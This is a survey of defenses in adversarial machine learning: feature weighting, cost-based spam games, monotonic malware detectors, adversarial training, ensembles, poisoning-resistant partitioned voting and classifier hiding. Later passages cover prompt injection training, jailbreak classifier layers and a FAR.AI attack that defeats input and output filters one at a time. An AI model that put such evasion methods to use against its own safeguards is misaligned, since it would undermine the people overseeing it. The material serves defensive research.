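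Two years later Dekel and Shamir, in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, replaced the quadratic program with a linear programming approximation and gave a second version that learns from one example at a time. Both versions penalize the largest weight instead of the sum of squared weights, which leads directly to even weights.

### Spreading the weight

*Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness* (Kolcz and Teo, 2009) proposed aiming for even weights, which a defender can do without modeling any particular attack. Suppose a spam message has 20 words typical of spam, whose weights add up to 6, and the filter blocks anything above 3. If four of the words have a weight of 1.5 each and the rest have none, the spammer needs to misspell only two words. If all 20 have a weight of 0.3, he has to misspell ten. Likewise, if no word typical of legitimate mail lowers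 the score by more than 0.3, he has to add at least ten of them.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, explain that an attacker can often guess which features have the largest weights. One of Kolcz and Teo's methods averages the weights of many linear classifiers, each trained on a random subset of the features, so that weaker features get some weight in the classifiers that lack the strong ones. The averaged classifier is no slower to use than a single one. But it gives strong features too little weight and weak features too much, so it may be less accurate on unaltered mail.

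Whether even weights help depends on how the attacker can change the input. An attacker who can change one feature by 1 can move the score by 3 if the weights are (3, 0, 0, 0), but by only 1 if they are (1, 1, 1, 1). An attacker who can change every feature by 0.5 can move the first score by 1.5 and the second by 2. A spammer who edits words is closer to the first attacker, while someone who adds faint noise to every pixel of an image is like the second. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* concludes that a suitable penalty on the weights can make linear classifiers far more secure, but that the right penalty depends on the attack.

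### A game between spammer and filter

None of these methods accounts for the attacker's cost of making a change. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) had built their analysis around costs in *Adversarial Classification*, two years before Globerson and Roweis. In their game, the defender incurs a cost for each feature he measures, gains from correct decisions and loses from errors. The attacker incurs a cost for each feature he changes and gains when a harmful input gets through. Both sides know all the costs, and the attacker also knows the classifier.

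The classifier is naive Bayes, which adds up a score for each feature of a message. Each score is the logarithm of how many times more common the feature's value is in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter classifies the message as spam if the total passes a threshold, which depends on how the defender values each outcome. If a correct decision is worth 1, a missed spam message −1, and a blocked legitimate message −10, the filter should block only when the odds of spam are better than 5.5 to 1. If a blocked legitimate message is worth −1,000, the odds must be better than 500 to 1.

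The attacker looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the message below the threshold, and makes them if they cost less than he gains. Suppose a message is 3.2 above the threshold and each added character costs 0.1. Adding "linguistics" would lower the score by 3 and cost 1.1, "noun" would lower it by 2 and cost 0.4, and "verb" would lower it by 1.5 and cost 0.4. "Linguistics" alone isn't enough, but "noun" and "verb" together lower the score by 3.5 at a cost of 0.8, so he adds those two. With thousands of words, this is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard in general. Dalvi and colleagues solved it to any chosen precision by rounding the scores and building up the answer one feature at a time.

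The defender then adjusts the classifier. He knows how the attacker will disguise each spam message, so he can calculate how likely spam is to arrive in any given form x′:

P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every message x that the attacker would turn into x′

The adjusted filter changes only its estimate of how likely spam is to look like a given message, because nobody disguises legitimate mail. Suppose a spam message scores 2.5 above the threshold and each harmless word lowers the score by 1. The spammer adds three words, which puts the message 0.5 below the threshold. Removing any one of the three would put it back above, so there are several spam messages that a spammer would have turned into this one. The filter adds the probabilities of those messages to its estimate of how likely spam is to look like this.

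Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The spammer gained 20 for each message that got through. He lost 1 for each word he added in one scenario, 0.1 for each character he added in another, and 1 for each word he replaced with a synonym in a third. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages got through.

| Spammer's method | Naive Bayes, blocked ham costs 10 | Adjusted classifier, blocked ham costs 10 | Naive Bayes, blocked ham costs 1,000 | Adjusted classifier, blocked ham costs 1,000 |
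|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | Not reported | 165 | Not reported |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 | 481 | 164 |
| Adding characters | 477 | 94 | 477 | 165 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 | 414 | 229 |

Disguising spam with added words defeated naive Bayes completely, and the adjustment reversed all of the damage. When the disguise used synonyms, the adjustment recovered only part of the loss. The adjusted classifier blocked at most one legitimate message in any of these tests, while naive Bayes blocked one or two. Each decision took less than 5 milliseconds. The tests left out the effort of measuring features, because a spam filter can read words with almost none.

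### If the spammer doesn't play along

Dalvi and colleagues state openly that the adjusted classifier assumes the spammer responds to the original one with as few changes as possible. This assumption is fragile. If the spammer in the example adds four harmless words instead of three, his message ends 1.5 below the threshold, and removing any one of them still leaves it 0.5 below. The filter then finds no spam message that a spammer making the fewest changes would have disguised in this way, so it falls back on naive Bayes and lets the message through.

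The filter also does worse when nobody attacks. If naive Bayes would block a message that a spammer could easily have disguised, the filter takes the undisguised message for legitimate. This is how the adjustment removed the false alarms. But in the word-adding scenario, all 481 spam messages either passed already or could pass with at most 20 added words. With the penalty for blocking a legitimate message set at 10, naive Bayes caught 387 of them, and the formula would have let all 387 through if a spammer had sent them unaltered. The defender could run both classifiers and block whatever either one classifies as spam, but that would bring back the few false alarms of naive Bayes, and the spammer with four words would still get through.

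Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides take turns, with the spammer fitting a new naive Bayes model to the filter's decisions in each round. In the word-adding scenario, the defender's results kept alternating between two values. The harmless words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so he dropped them. They then looked harmless again, and he went back to them. Here, too, the spammer was simpler than a real one, because he always treated the filter as naive Bayes.

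Biggio, Fumera and Roli had based some of their earlier work on this model. In 2010 they called its assumptions unrealistic and said their results from it were therefore inconclusive.

### Attackers who substitute

The adjusted classifier had more trouble with synonyms than with any other disguise, and in 2014 Li and Vorobeychik's *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* showed that synonyms are a problem for feature selection in general. Designers often shorten the list of features to make a classifier faster and less likely to fit noise. If "cheap" and "inexpensive" carry the same information, a selection method keeps only one, usually the more common. The filter stays as accurate on ordinary mail, but a spammer can now replace "cheap" with "inexpensive", for which the filter has no feature. He therefore loses almost nothing by deleting a word that has a synonym, although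 Globerson and Roweis counted such a deletion as a loss to him.

A simple remedy is to merge the features that an attacker can exchange for one another, so that the filter checks whether any word from the group is present. The character sequences of Sculley and colleagues do something similar for misspellings. Li and Vorobeychik also proposed a more general method, which trains a classifier, finds the attacker's best disguise for each harmful example, adds the disguised examples as new constraints, and trains again. The training includes a penalty that favors short feature lists, so it weighs the benefit of a shorter list against the added risk. They report that the method did much better than the alternatives they compared it with. Both remedies need a complete list of possible substitutions. Such a list was easier to imagine in 2014, when a spammer could look up synonyms in a thesaurus,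 than it is now that a language model can rewrite the whole message.

Zhang and colleagues reached a similar view of feature selection in 2016, using spam and malicious PDF files. They found that choosing the features that give the best accuracy can make a classifier easier to evade. They proposed choosing features by both accuracy and the average number of changes an attacker needs to get a harmful input through, and letting the defender set the weight of the second. The method takes a lot of computation because each candidate set of features needs its own trained classifier and simulated attack. Picking 100 features out of 500, one at a time, means training about 45,000 classifiers and simulating an attack on each.

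In 2017 Demontis and colleagues applied a simpler form of Kolcz and Teo's idea of even weights to a realistic problem. They used Drebin, a linear classifier that detects Android malware from features such as the permissions an app requests and the functions it calls, and put an upper and a lower limit on every weight during training. An attacker then had to change many more features to evade the detector, and the detection rate without an attack was only slightly lower.

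The weakness of spreading weight evenly across features is that it measures success by how many changes an attacker must make. That makes sense for spam, where each misspelling makes the advertisement less effective, but a malware author can add things that the phone's user never sees. In 2020 Pierazzi and colleagues wrote a program that transplants code from harmless apps into malicious ones, choosing the pieces whose features most lower the detector's score. It evaded both Drebin and the version hardened by Demontis and colleagues, taking a few minutes per app on average. Even weighting forced the program to transplant more code, but it did so automatically.

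### Features that can only raise suspicion

A malware author can add almost anything to a program but can't freely remove the harmful parts. Biggio and Roli note that this often limits attacks on detectors that inspect a program's code, so an attacker can raise the count of an instruction but not lower it. A monotonic classifier takes advantage of this limit by never lowering its suspicion score when a feature increases. In a linear classifier, this means that no weight may be negative.

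Suppose an ordinary detector gives a malicious program 3 points for two suspicious functions and blocks anything above 1. It subtracts 0.5 for each piece of text copied from a well-known program, which it treats as a sign of innocence. If the attacker adds five pieces, the score falls to 0.5 and the program gets through. A monotonic detector has no negative weights, so the score stays at 3 or higher whatever the attacker adds. Defenses that spread the weight across features only make the attacker add more.

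The designer has to choose the features with the same care. A malware detector that looks for encrypted content should use the number of encrypted kilobytes in a file rather than the encrypted share, because an attacker can lower the share by adding plain text. If 80 of a file's 100 kilobytes are encrypted, adding 300 kilobytes of plain text lowers the share from 80% to 20% but leaves the number of encrypted kilobytes at 80.

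Incer and colleagues at Berkeley tested a monotonic detector in 2018 on more than a million programs from VirusTotal. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught about 62% of malware that was newer than its training data, a drop of about 13% compared with an ordinary classifier. The loss comes from ignoring evidence that a program is harmless. For example, a backup program that encrypts files and changes system settings looks suspicious, and a monotonic detector can't count a trusted publisher's signature in the program's favor.

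In July 2019 Microsoft reported that it had added monotonic models to Defender's antivirus software, where they run alongside other models. It gave the example of LockerGoga, ransomware that carried valid digital signatures and could easily get past a detector that treats signatures as a sign that a file is safe. A company with many detectors can use a monotonic one for what it does best and leave the hard cases to the others, which limits the loss of accuracy on unmodified files. In 2025 Gimenez and colleagues proposed malware detectors whose structure guarantees that a defined set of changes cannot help the attacker.

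A monotonic classifier gives no protection when the attacker can hide features. He can compress or encrypt a malicious program inside a harmless-looking one that unpacks it only when run, so a detector that reads the file no longer finds the suspicious functions. In a 2019 contest held by the security company Endgame and two partners, participants had to get 50 malicious programs past three detectors while keeping the programs working. One detector was a neural network without negative weights, and the winner got all 50 programs past all three. Similarly, a spammer couldn't get past a monotonic filter by padding his messages, but he could still do so by misspelling or replacing words.

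### Adversarial training

The objective of Globerson and Roweis has a close relative in deep learning. Neural networks that recognize images make mistakes when someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice. To prevent this, Madry and colleagues proposed in 2017 to minimize

the average over the training images of max L(w, x + δ, y)

where L is the loss, δ is a change to the image x, and the maximum runs over all the changes that the attacker may make, for example adding or subtracting up to 8 from every color value on a scale from 0 to 255. If δ could only set K features to zero and the network were linear, this would be the problem that Globerson and Roweis solved, apart from their penalty on the weights. There may be no direct line of descent, and Biggio and Roli complain that researchers on deep networks rediscovered much that people working on spam and malware already knew.

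The main practical difference is in computing the inner maximum. In a linear classifier, the defender can find the worst deletion by sorting. In a neural network, nobody knows how to find the worst change exactly, so the training program searches for a damaging one by taking several small steps, each in the direction that increases the loss. It then updates the network on the altered image. Madry and colleagues used seven steps, which made training take roughly eight times as much computation. If the search misses the worst change, the network is trained on changes that are too weak, and later attackers with a better search can fool it.

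In 2017, the network of Madry and colleagues correctly labeled 87% of ordinary images from a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and 46% of the images altered by their strongest attack. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had raised these figures to about 94% and 74%, with much larger networks and a great deal of artificially generated training data. Ordinary networks label more than 99% of the unaltered images correctly, so the defense still reduces accuracy on those images, though by less than in 2017. An attacker could also still fool the best network on about a quarter of the images. The training protects only against the changes in the formula. A network that withstands small changes to every pixel may fail when someone rotates the image or puts a sticker on the object, just as the filter trained against deleted words didn't protect against added ones.

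Companies now train language models in a similar way. The main concern is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a web page or an email that it reads for a user. Google reported in 2025 that it had trained its Gemini models on injections produced by automated attacks. In December 2025 OpenAI described a similar cycle for the agent in its Atlas browser. A second language model, trained as an attacker, looks for injections that work, and OpenAI then trains the agent to resist them. OpenAI said it did not expect the problem ever to be solved completely. A defender working with images can at least list the changes he has trained against, but nobody has a comparable list for text, because an attacker can phrase the same instruction in any number of ways. Training covers only the phrasings that the automated attacker finds and whatever the model generalizes from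 them.

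## Combining several classifiers

A multiple classifier system, or ensemble, combines the outputs of several classifiers on the same input into one decision. Designers first used ensembles because they are usually more accurate than one classifier. Some also expected them to be harder to attack, for two reasons. An attacker who alters an input at test time has to fool several classifiers instead of one. If the classifiers train on different data, an attacker who poisons the training data may affect only some of them, and the others can outvote those.

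### What the combining rule demands of an attacker

The number of components an attacker has to fool depends on how the system combines them. Snort, an open-source intrusion detector, raises an alarm if any one of its tests detects an attack, so an attacker has to get past them all. If 11 detectors decide by majority vote, the attacker has to get past six. SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, adds up the scores of several hundred tests and compares the total with a threshold. A spammer can get a message through by avoiding the few tests with the largest scores.

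Adding classifiers' scores can make a system easier to fool than its strictest classifier alone. Suppose a lock adds a fingerprint score and a face score, each between 0 and 1, and opens when the total reaches 1.2. A fake finger that scores 0.95 opens it for anyone whose face scores 0.25. In 2010 Biggio and colleagues cited evidence that attackers could fake just one body trait and evade systems that check several.

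Voting also helps only if the detectors make different mistakes. If each of 11 detectors misses 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, a majority vote misses about 3 attacks in 10,000, but it still misses 10% if they all miss the same ones. An attacker who knows the system will look for attacks that all the detectors miss.

### Eleven views of a packet

In *Using an Ensemble of One-Class SVM Classifiers to Harden Payload-based Anomaly Detection* (2006), Perdisci, Gu and Lee tried to build detectors that analyze the same packet in different ways, to stop the disguised packets that had evaded PAYL. These blending attacks encode and pad an exploit until its byte frequencies match those of normal traffic, and they also worked against a version of PAYL that counts pairs of neighboring bytes. Longer sequences are harder to imitate, but there are too many to count. Pairs give 65,536 features,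 while three-byte sequences give almost 17 million.

Perdisci and colleagues counted pairs of bytes a fixed distance apart. One detector counted pairs of neighboring bytes, the next counted pairs with one byte between them, and so on up to a gap of ten bytes. For each of the 11 detectors, they merged the 65,536 counts into between 10 and 160 groups and trained a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data without needing examples of attacks. The system classified a packet as an attack if most of the detectors flagged it.

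They trained the detectors on one day of requests to their department's web server and measured false alarms on four later days, which had 1,315,433 packets. They also collected 18 attacks, including one blending attack designed to evade the version of PAYL that counts pairs of bytes. An attack counted as detected if the system flagged at least one of its packets.

| Detector | False alarms when it caught 17 attacks | False alarms when it caught all 18 |
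|---|---|---|
| PAYL, single bytes | 0.15% | 4.02% |
| PAYL, neighboring pairs | 0.02% | Missed the blending attack even at 11.3% |
| Majority of 11 support vector machines, 40 groups each | 0.004% | 0.49% |
| One PAYL-style detector, pairs merged into 10 groups | Not reported | About 0.1% |

The ensemble clearly beat both versions of PAYL, though its false positive rate of 0.49% still amounts to about 6,500 false alarms in four days. The single detector in the last row did even better, but Perdisci and colleagues preferred the ensemble because an attacker could easily adapt the blending attack to a single detector. They also found that combining 11 PAYL-style detectors was no better than using the best one alone, probably because these detectors made the same errors.

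Perdisci and colleagues argue that their ensemble is secure because an attacker would have to imitate the frequencies of all seven-byte sequences in normal traffic. Doing so would fool the six detectors with the smallest gaps, which form a majority. But there may be easier ways to fool them, since the attacker only has to match the merged pair counts at six distances. Perdisci and colleagues did not build an attack on their own ensemble, and the blending attack it caught was made for a different detector.

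### Dividing a spam filter's tests

In *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* (2009), Biggio, Fumera and Roli pointed out that the case for ensembles in security had rested mainly on intuition. They tried two approaches with SpamAssassin and 75,419 real messages from 2007.

One experiment divided 619 tests into six groups and added one group at a time, as developers do when spammers invent new tricks. It simulated a spammer who knew all the scores and could change any test result at a cost equal to the change in score. Once the filter had several hundred tests, spam disguised to get past the previous version earned the spammer less than undisguised spam. He gained again after adapting to the new tests, but the gain shrank as more tests were added, because disguising the spam cost more. Part of the improvement came from the filter becoming stricter, since new tests raised the scores of spam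 while the threshold stayed the same. The experiment also relied on the unrealistic assumptions of Dalvi and colleagues' cost model.

The other approach divides the existing tests among several classifiers and blocks a message if any of them flags it. Suppose a single classifier gives 3 points for suspicious wording and 0.5 for each of four weaker signs, and blocks at 3.5. A message with all five scores 5, and the spammer can get it through by changing the wording alone. If one classifier instead checks the wording and another gives each weaker sign 1 point and blocks at 2, the spammer has to change the wording and remove three of the weaker signs. The second classifier learns to use the weak signs because it is trained without the strong one. But it also blocks a legitimate message with two weak signs, which would have scored only 1 with the single classifier.

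Biggio and colleagues compared a single linear classifier with ensembles of 3 and 11 classifiers. In each ensemble, one component was SpamAssassin's text classifier, and the remaining 541 tests were divided at random among the others. The simulated spammer knew every weight. When he could switch off one test per message, the single classifier missed about 70% of spam, and the ensembles missed between 35% and 45%. On average, evading an ensemble took up to twice as many changes as evading the single classifier.

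Without an attack, the ensembles missed more spam than the single classifier and blocked slightly more legitimate mail. If one blocked legitimate message counts as much as 100 missed spams, their total error was two to three times as high.

### Averaging many linear filters

In 2010 Biggio and colleagues tested two standard ways of building ensembles. Bagging trains each classifier on its own random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement, so some messages appear several times and others not at all. The random subspace method, which is very similar to Kolcz and Teo's averaging, trains each classifier on a random subset of the features. Both methods then average the classifiers' outputs.

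Averaging linear classifiers produces another linear classifier. The spammer faces one set of weights, so the argument that he has to fool several components doesn't apply. Biggio and colleagues instead expected averaging to help by making the weights more even, as Kolcz and Teo had recommended.

They simulated attacks as follows:

1. Train the filter on ordinary mail and sort its features by the size of their weights.
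2. For each spam message, go down the list, removing words that count as signs of spam and adding words that count as signs of legitimate mail.
3. Stop after a set number of changes, and measure how well the filter still separates spam from legitimate mail.
4. Repeat with a higher limit.

This is the strongest possible attack on such a filter for a given number of word changes, and it assumes that the spammer knows every weight. Biggio and colleagues swapped randomly chosen pairs in the sorted list to simulate a spammer who can only guess the weights, and shuffled the whole list to simulate one who knows nothing about them.

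Accuracy was measured as the area under the curve of spam caught against legitimate mail blocked, up to the point where 10% of legitimate mail is blocked, scaled so that a perfect filter scores 100%. The word-based filters all scored above 99% before any attack. The table shows how many words a spammer had to change to bring logistic regression (a common linear classifier) and its ensembles down to 80%.

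| Spammer's knowledge of the weights | Words changed per message |
|---|---|
| Complete | Fewer than 20 |
| Partial | More than 60 |
| None | More than 400 |

A spammer who had complete knowledge of the filter and made enough changes to messages reduced every filter's score to zero. Bagging always delayed the decline. Training the classifiers on random feature subsets helped logistic regression slightly when more than five classifiers were combined, but never helped the support vector machine.

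The results differed when the features were SpamAssassin's 549 usable tests. Nine of these belong to its text classifier and are far more informative than the rest. SpamAssassin's developers don't trust the weights a learning algorithm produces, so they adjust them by hand. Biggio and colleagues measured how evenly each method spread the weight across the tests, from 0 if one test has all of it to 1 if all tests have equal weight.

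| How the weights were set | Accuracy without attack | Evenness |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 97.4% | 0.60 |
| One support vector machine | 98.3% | 0.15 |
| Bagging, 20 machines | 98.5% | 0.16 |
| 20 machines, each using 30% of the tests | 96.8% | 0.43 |

Against a spammer with complete knowledge, the hand-set weights held up much better than the single machine or bagging. Random subsets matched them against strong attacks and sometimes did better, because many of the 20 machines lacked some of the nine best tests and had to rely on others, whereas every bagged machine had all nine. The hand-set weights lost their advantage when the spammer had only partial knowledge, and did worse than the single machine when he had none. A defender gives up about a percentage point of accuracy for protection that helps only against a well-informed attacker.

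### Weighting experts by their record

In 2010, Barreno and colleagues borrowed a method from game theory that weights the classifiers in an ensemble, called experts, by their past performance and updates the weights while the ensemble runs. The experts can be any classifiers, such as ones built to resist different attacks. The defender doesn't have to trust the training data, and the method allows for an attacker who controls all of it and can change his method at every step.

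In one standard version, every expert starts with a weight of 1. For each new input, the defender picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows its answer. After learning the correct answer, the defender multiplies the weight of every expert that was wrong by a number slightly below 1. With 10 experts and 10,000 decisions, the best number is about 0.958. An expert with 200 more errors than another then has about 1/5,300 of the other's weight.

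The regret of this method is the number of errors it makes beyond those of the best single expert, which nobody can identify until the end. *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, the 2006 textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi to which Barreno and colleagues refer, proves that with M experts and K decisions the expected regret is at most

√((K/2) ln M)

For 10 experts and 10,000 decisions, the bound is √(5,000 × 2.303), or about 107 errors, about 1% of the decisions. Over a million decisions, it is about 1,073 errors, or 0.1%. Even 1,000 experts raise the bound for 10,000 decisions only to about 186 errors, so the defender can respond to a successful attack by adding an expert that recognizes it, as Barreno and colleagues suggest.

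The bound holds whatever the attacker does, provided that he can't predict which expert the defender will draw. In 2008 Biggio, Fumera and Roli, in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, had also used randomness in an ensemble to hide its decision function. The bound limits only regret, which compares the defender with the best of his own experts. If one attack fools all ten and the best of them makes 4,000 errors, the bound is 4,107 errors.

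It also provides little assurance against attacks that fool different experts in turn. Suppose attack A fools only the first of two experts, attack B fools only the second, and the attacker alternates between them. Each expert is wrong half the time, and a defender who picks one of them is wrong about half the time too. A filter that blocked whatever either expert flagged would stop both attacks. Finally, the method needs the correct answer after each decision, which the operator of an intrusion detector may not learn for weeks, if ever.

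### Attacks that fool every component

Later research found that one altered input often fools many models. Biggio and Roli credit a 2013 study with first showing that attacks transfer between learning algorithms. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on handwritten digits, including a neural network, a decision tree and a support vector machine. Images altered to fool one kind often fooled the others, and some fooled a majority vote of all five. The models had learned from similar data and relied on similar features, so their mistakes were far from independent.

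An attacker who knows the ensemble can search for one change that defeats all its components together, rather than relying on a change that fools one component to fool the others. *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong* (He and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to three combined defenses for image recognition. The first compared a network's answer on an image with its answers on simplified copies, made by reducing the number of colors and smoothing out detail, and rejected the image if the answers differed too much. The second compared a general classifier with specialists trained on groups of easily confused classes. The third combined three separately published detectors of altered images. The paper reported small changes that got past each combination.

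Their result means that a defender can't assume that several weak parts make a strong defense, though adding a part may still make an attack harder. If each part fails against small changes, one small change may well defeat them all, and only an attack on the complete system can show how large that change has to be.

In 2016 Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph showed how to find the smallest change to an image that reverses the decision of an ensemble of decision trees, which can contain hundreds of trees. An attacker can't simply follow the slope of the error, as he can with a neural network, because small changes to an input often don't change the ensemble's output at all. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a pixel is brighter than a certain value. The researchers represented every test and every possible outcome as a variable that is 0 or 1, and wrote down the rules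 that connect them. Standard optimization software could then find the smallest change.

Kantchelian and colleagues found random forests and boosted trees extremely easy to fool on handwritten digits. A random forest trains its trees on random samples of the data and features, much like the methods of Biggio and colleagues, while boosting trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Kantchelian and colleagues then made the boosted trees harder to fool by adding altered images in every round of training, a form of adversarial training, and report that this did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Using many trees had given little protection, so the improvement came from training on the attack.

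### Poison that reaches only some classifiers

In 2011 *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks* used bagging to defend against training-time attacks. Earlier work had found that bagging reduces the influence of outliers, especially if the random draws of training points pick the most unusual ones less often. The paper treats poisoned points as outliers and reports promising preliminary results on a spam filter and a detector of attacks on web servers.

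Ordinary bagging does little to keep poisoned training points out of individual classifiers. When each classifier's sample is as large as the original training set, it has a 63% chance of including any particular point. With five poison points, more than 99% of the classifiers see at least one. Sampling each poison point a tenth as often reduces the share of classifiers that see each one to about 10%. But this requires the defender to recognize the poison as unusual, and Koh and colleagues later showed how an attacker can make poison that passes an outlier filter.

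A defender can also isolate poisoned data by training each classifier on much less data. The micromodels of Cretu and colleagues did this, but failed when an attack appeared in every time slice. To guarantee protection, the defender must know how many classifiers a given number of poisoned points can affect.

### Votes that a few poison points cannot change

Levine and Feizi provided such a guarantee in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2021). They calculate a number from the content of each training point and use it to assign the point to one of k parts. They then train one classifier on each part and predict the class with the most votes. Because a point's part depends only on its own content, adding or deleting a point never moves any other point, and so affects only one classifier.

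Suppose 250 classifiers, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on an image, and 180 call it a dog and 70 a cat. Each vote an attacker switches from dog to cat narrows the gap by two. After 54 switched votes the count is 126 to 124, and the image is still classified as a dog. After 55 it is 125 to 125, and the outcome depends on the rule for ties. An added training point can change only one vote, so an attacker must add at least 55 points to change the answer. Altering an existing point can change two votes, because the altered point may move to a different part.

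The guarantee does not require trusted data, an outlier filter or knowledge of the attack. It applies to each answer separately, so it is weak when the vote is close. It ensures only that the answer stays the same, even if that answer was wrong to begin with.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that Madry and colleagues had used to test adversarial training. The last column gives the number of images that could be added with at least half of the test images still classified correctly.

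| Images | Classifiers | Training images for each | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Added images withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

The vote recovers much of the accuracy that the individual classifiers lose, but it reaches only 70%, compared with 99% for ordinary networks on these photographs. That is a large loss for withstanding nine poisoned images among 50,000. Adding classifiers doesn't always help. When the training set is split into 250 parts, each classifier trains on so few photographs that the votes scatter over several classes and the margins shrink.

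Splitting the training data reduces accuracy much less if the attacker can change only the labels, because each classifier can then use all the images without labels, and only the labels need to be split. With 250 classifiers, the vote got 90.3% of the photographs right, and at least half of the test images withstood 124 changed labels.

Jia, Cao and Gong proved a similar guarantee for bagging in 2021, provided that each classifier trains on only a few randomly drawn points. If each trains on 30 of 60,000 digits and 100 are poisoned, only about 5% of the classifiers train on any poisoned digits. They reported that 91.1% of test digits were classified correctly and guaranteed to stay so if an attacker added, deleted or changed any 100 training images. Because the draws are random, the defender must estimate the vote from a limited number of classifiers, so the guarantee has a small chance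 of being wrong.

In 2022 Wang, Levine and Feizi argued that this tradeoff may be unavoidable. They conjectured that if even the best learner needs n examples to get an input right, no defense can withstand more than roughly N/n poison points in a training set of N. If it needs 1,000 photographs, a training set of 50,000 could withstand only tens of poisoned ones. If they are right, better protection would have to come from classifiers that learn from fewer examples, rather than from better ways of voting.

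### Layers and partitions in 2025 and 2026

NIST's 2025 taxonomy lists voting ensembles among the defenses against poisoning, but partitioned training has remained largely a research method. The defender has to train every classifier and run all of them on each input. Partitioned training is especially unsuitable for large language models. To withstand 250 poisoned documents that fall into 250 different parts of the training data, an answer needs a lead of more than 500 votes, so the defender needs more than 500 models, each trained on less than 0.2% of the text.

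The idea takes less computation when a trained model reads documents to answer a question, because nothing has to be retrained. In 2024 Xiang and colleagues proposed RobustRAG, which has a language model answer separately from each document in the search results and then combines the answers. If one of ten documents is planted, it can corrupt only one of the ten answers. The method doesn't suit questions whose answer is spread over several documents, and it fails if an attacker's pages make up most of the search results.

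Companies commonly protect language models from test-time attacks with layers of classifiers. One classifier checks the user's request and another checks the model's answer. In early 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested such a pair on 10,000 automatically written jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get forbidden answers from a model. It reported that the pair cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate for ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7% more computation. In a public contest soon afterwards, four participants got past all eight levels of the protected system.

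A few months later, McKenzie and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI showed how an attacker can defeat such layers one at a time. They built a set of filters that stopped every attempt by an existing attack method. Their own attack searched separately for text that got past the check on requests and for text that, when the model repeated it in its answer, got past the check on answers. It then joined the pieces. The attack succeeded 71% of the time, and 33% of the time when the attacker had to prepare everything on a stand-in system.

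In January 2026 Anthropic described a new version whose components differ more. One part examines the model's internal activity, while another reads the text of the whole exchange. A lightweight check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifiers, so the system used about one-fortieth of the compute needed to run a full classifier on everything. Anthropic reports that it wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests. Like Perdisci and colleagues, its designers rely on combining views that are hard to deceive at the same time, but they also paid people to attack the complete system.

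## Hiding the classifier and limiting what attackers learn

The more an attacker knows about a classifier, the easier it is to evade. In the 2010 tests by Biggio and colleagues, a spammer who knew nothing about a filter's weights had to change more than 20 times as many words as one who knew them all. In 2006 the Berkeley researchers proposed information hiding as a defense against test-time attacks. This defense is limited because a classifier has to answer its users, so an attacker can learn about it by sending inputs and observing the answers, which researchers call probing.

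### What a defender can hide

Both Berkeley papers assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. The same software runs at many sites, and anyone can take a copy apart. If a password leaks, the defender can change it in a minute, but replacing a leaked algorithm may take years. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues went further and assumed that the attacker often knows some or all of the training data too, for example from eavesdropping on a network while the detector trains. They preferred to overestimate the attacker. The defender can still try to hide five things:

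- **Training data.** Hiding it makes it harder to work out the state of the classifier. But training data has to resemble the real world, and the attacker lives in the same world. Anyone facing a detector of malicious PDF files knows that it learned from harmless and malicious PDF files, as *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) points out.
- **Features.** In 2006 Barreno and colleagues thought a secret list of features might be realistic for systems with only a few installations.
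- **Parameters**, such as weights and thresholds. An attacker who has the algorithm and the training data can calculate them. The 2010 survey suggests that a complex model may be harder to infer, but a model that is too complex also does worse on new data.
- **Scores.** Neither paper treats these separately. The attacker in their analysis sees only whether the classifier accepted or rejected an input.
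- **The decision itself.** The defender can try not to let the sender find out what happened to a message.

How well the training data stays secret depends on who trains the classifier. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) recalls Graham's 2002 argument that a spammer can't know which words would outweigh the suspicious ones in an advertisement. The spammer needs words that are unusually common in the recipient's own mail, such as the names of friends and terms from work, and these differ for each recipient. The argument holds for a filter that one person trains on one inbox. A filter or intrusion detector that learns from many users encounters new attacks sooner, but Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that an attacker with access to the shared classifier can test intrusions on it until one passes.

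### Cutting and faking the feedback

Spammers used to learn easily whether their messages arrived. A bounce, the automatic reply to undeliverable mail, shows that a message didn't arrive. A remote image shows the sender that a message got through, because the recipient's mail program has to fetch the picture from the sender's server.

At a spam conference in 2004, Graham-Cumming described two attacks on POPFile, a spam filter he had written. In one, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the other, he put a remote image in each message to learn which ones arrived, and trained a second filter on the words in those messages. After he had sent 10,000 messages to one user, the second filter identified a small set of words that would get a spam past POPFile. He called this attack impractical and pointed out that the recipient can stop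 it by switching off remote images. The 2010 survey also lists this defense, along with eliminating bounces.

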